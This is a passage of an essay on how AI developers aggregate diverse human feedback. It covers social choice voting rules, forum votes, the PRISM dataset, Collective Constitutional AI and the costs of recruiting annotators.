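Developers who do want to count opinions must still choose how to count them. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) draws on social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. In one of its examples, 23 people rank three options, which could be three chatbot answers.

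| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Each answer wins under a different well-known voting rule. An instant run-off eliminates C, which has the fewest first choices, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. The Borda count gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, so C wins with 25 points against 24 for B and 20 for A. The ranked-pairs method uses the head-to-head results, which form a cycle because A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. It drops the narrowest result, A's win over B, so B wins.

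Conitzer and colleagues point out that some standard forms of feedback training implicitly use the Borda count. In this example, a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons would favour C, the answer that the fewest people put first. The Borda count is also sensitive to near-copies. Suppose someone adds a reworded version of B that everybody ranks just below the original. If the four answers earn three, two, one and no points by rank, B gets 47, C 35 and A 32. The winner changes from C to B, although nobody has changed how they rank the original three answers. Forum threads contain many near-copies when several people paste similar chatbot replies.

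By Gabriel's argument, forum votes can't be the source of a model's values, however representative the voters are. People who upvoted a reply about a family quarrel weren't choosing principles for a chatbot, and the people who now use the chatbot never agreed to live by their choices. The votes could still inform a debate about principles. Conitzer and colleagues' position makes the problem easier to fix, because they accept that a suitably representative group could stand in for everyone a model affects. To use its votes this way, a platform would have to find such a group among its users and adopt a voting rule under which nobody gains by opening extra accounts.

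### Standards for the job

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think that preferences are the wrong target altogether. People construct their preferences from values and reasons, revise them, and often have no preference between two very different options. A model should instead follow standards suited to its role, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, doesn't pretend that a hard choice is easy, and refuses to harm other people on a user's behalf. Everyone with a stake in the system should help negotiate these standards.

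They add that feedback training already works roughly like this, whatever developers call it. An annotator who decides which of two replies is more helpful is applying a standard of helpfulness, and may personally want something else. On this view, when the OpenAI summarisation project trained labellers to share the researchers' idea of a good summary, it made the data a poor sample of public taste but used a proper way to teach a standard, if the standard is good.

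On this view, who belongs to a forum matters less than what its members reward. Votes on r/AskCulinary are useful evidence because a helpful reply to a cook there is much like a helpful reply from an assistant. Hearts from Meta's users are poor evidence because a cheerful goodbye doesn't make an assistant good at its job.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues apply their argument to cases where most annotators are insensitive to discrimination. If most annotators don't notice an antisemitic trope, they will mark the text containing it as harmless, and a model trained on their labels will cause harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would choose annotators from the people most affected by a harm, who also tend to know more about it. Where disagreement is severe, they suggest that a developer might even give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

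A weakness of the second remedy is that the strongest objection to a reply that treats a gay couple as ordinary may come from someone who hates gay people. The rule protects minorities only after someone has decided which objections deserve weight, and the negotiation was supposed to produce the standards for deciding that. A company could also write those standards by itself and call them the norms of a good assistant.

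*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analysed ratings that 1,394 people gave to chatbots' replies. People generally rated toxic replies lower and carefully reasoned replies higher, but those who wrote more toxic messages rated toxic replies higher. A model fitted to each person's preferences would therefore become more abusive with abusive users. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead have an assistant try to calm an angry user who wants to hurt someone.

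### Competence on questions that have better answers

Lambert writes in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that developers use preferences "when there is no right answer". Forum votes also cover many questions that do have a right answer, or at least better and worse ones. Someone who asks a chatbot about the causes of the First World War probably wants to know what the evidence supports. A moderated forum such as r/AskHistorians is a better guide to that than a representative sample of adults, which could show a developer what most people believe.

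Adding independent voters makes a majority more accurate if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and less accurate if each is more likely to be wrong. Suppose 101 people vote independently on which of two historical explanations is better. If each has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If a popular myth lowers each person's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time. With three historians who are each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 90% of the time.

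Most voting rules treat every voter alike, a property social choice theorists call *anonymity*. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether AI developers need to treat evaluators alike, since some have more experience than others and some follow the rest. They cite 1982 work by Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush on combining independent judgments, in which the ideal weight for each person's judgment is the logarithm of their odds of being right. So a historian who is right 80% of the time should get about seven times the weight of someone who is right 55% of the time.

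For questions like these, the age and politics of a forum's members matter only if they affect the members' accuracy, so it mostly doesn't matter that Reddit's users don't resemble the public. The success of reward models trained on Stack Exchange votes supports this. But the method depends on voters judging independently, and herding undermines that. Outsiders also can't give knowledgeable voters extra weight, because the scores don't show who voted.

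The greater danger lies in deciding which questions to leave to experts. A historian can explain why a town put up a monument but has no special authority to say whether the town should keep it. Experts can also be wrong about the people they study. Until 1973 the American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder, and a model trained on psychiatrists' judgments before then would have learned to do the same. Gay people knew something about their own lives that the profession had missed. The need for competent judgments is therefore sometimes a reason to include more kinds of people, and Conitzer and colleagues argue that a varied group is less likely to overlook something important.

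### What 1,500 recruited people preferred

Everyone in this dispute, apart from those who would rely on expertise, has some use for a deliberately chosen sample of people. The best-known is PRISM, the collection of chatbot ratings that several of the studies above reused. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,500 people born in 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, matched the American and British samples to the census on age, sex and ethnicity, and ran 33 separate national studies elsewhere so that Europeans would not fill the remaining places. Participants chose their own topics, though the instructions steered two thirds of the conversations towards personal values or controversial subjects. They then rated up to four replies on a sliding scale.

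PRISM's ranking of models differed from that of Chatbot Arena, whose visitors choose to take part. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some small open models, such as Zephyr 7B, did much better. The different mix of people may be one reason. But Arena's visitors also ask more about programming, and PRISM instructed its models to limit replies to 50 words, so the comparison can't show how much recruitment affected the rankings.

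Kirk and colleagues tested more directly how the choice of people who give feedback affects the result. They drew groups of 100 people from the American sample, found each group's favourite model, and looked at how much other participants liked it. All-male groups tended to pick models that the whole sample liked less than the models mixed groups picked. Compared with the picks of representative groups, the models all-white groups picked were slightly more popular with the whole sample but less popular with people who weren't white.

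Even the most popular model in the American sample won only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. Participants also disagreed about whether a model should mirror them. On average, they rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values or culture at 54 out of 100, with answers spread widely across the scale. They agreed far more on the importance of factual, fluent and helpful replies, with averages between 86 and 89.

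PRISM's participants still don't represent the world's population. They all spoke English and did paid tasks online, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

### Rules written by a thousand Americans

Another approach is to ask people for principles. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* method, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges which of two responses follows them better. These judgments replace many human comparisons. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) let members of the public write the list.

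The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region, excluding people who had never heard of generative AI. The participants cast 38,252 votes on statements about how a chatbot should behave, using Polis, an online tool where people submit short statements and vote on each other's. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive material and statements that training couldn't put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report crimes, leaving 275 statements.

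To choose among these, they grouped voters with similar voting records, which produced two groups. They then scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other, a form of bridging. A statement backed by 95% of the larger group and 45% of the smaller one would have about 77% support overall but a score of only 0.43. The cut-off was 0.723, roughly the score of a statement with 85% support in both groups.

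About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in the one Anthropic was using for its Claude models. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality, and accessibility for people with disabilities. Compared with Anthropic's, it more often described what a model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The two did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But its answers to Pew's opinion questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to Americans' answers, across the whole political range. The researchers think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often, which is consistent with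 the public's emphasis on impartiality. So a developer can't assume that letting the public choose a model's rules through a fair procedure will produce a model that mirrors public opinion.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is still a kind of majority rule. The scoring protects a minority only if it is large enough to form one of the voting groups. If 2% of the participants reject a principle because it harms people like them, and everyone else agrees with it, the principle scores about 0.96 and easily passes. The wording may also hide disagreement, since nearly everyone can support an "unbiased" chatbot while disagreeing about what bias is. Gabriel had warned that agreement on abstract principles often conceals such disputes.

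### Giving people something to disagree about

Even a varied group of annotators can't choose a view that nobody offers them, as Wu and Bodhwani point out. They cite the Community Alignment dataset, which researchers at Meta released in 2025, as an illustration. The Meta team surveyed about 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading language models did. The usual practice of drawing several responses from one model therefore gave annotators little chance to express their differences. The team instead prompted a model to write contrasting responses and collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them.

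Forums have an advantage here, because many different people write the replies, though chatbot-written replies, moderation and members' silence all narrow the range.

### What recruitment costs

Kirk and colleagues write that the expense and difficulty of collecting human feedback encourage developers to scrape preferences from sites such as Reddit. PRISM's participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, so their pay came to about £15,750. Their ratings can produce at most about 67,000 preference pairs, at about 23 pence each. At that rate, the 15 million Stack Exchange pairs that Wang and colleagues gathered would cost around £3.5 million before fees and staff time. Lambert says a typical commercial contract for such data costs about $500,000, and much of the first batches is thrown away. A large AI company could afford these sums, but most university groups could not.

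Paying participants doesn't ensure that they behave naturally. PRISM's participants had to hold six conversations, continue each one for at least two turns and rate every reply, whereas someone who upvotes an answer about a leaking dishwasher may have that problem themselves. The participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* knew that their votes would shape an AI system. This gives their choices an authority that forum votes lack, but it may also have made them more high-minded than they would be as users.

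PRISM offers some evidence of a gap between people's stated principles and their choices. Before the conversations, participants rated how important qualities such as factuality and creativity were to them. Afterwards, they rated how much each quality had influenced their choice of reply. The two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated, perhaps partly because of the task design. If people's principles predict their choices this poorly, a model trained on a constitution they wrote could differ noticeably from one trained on their votes.
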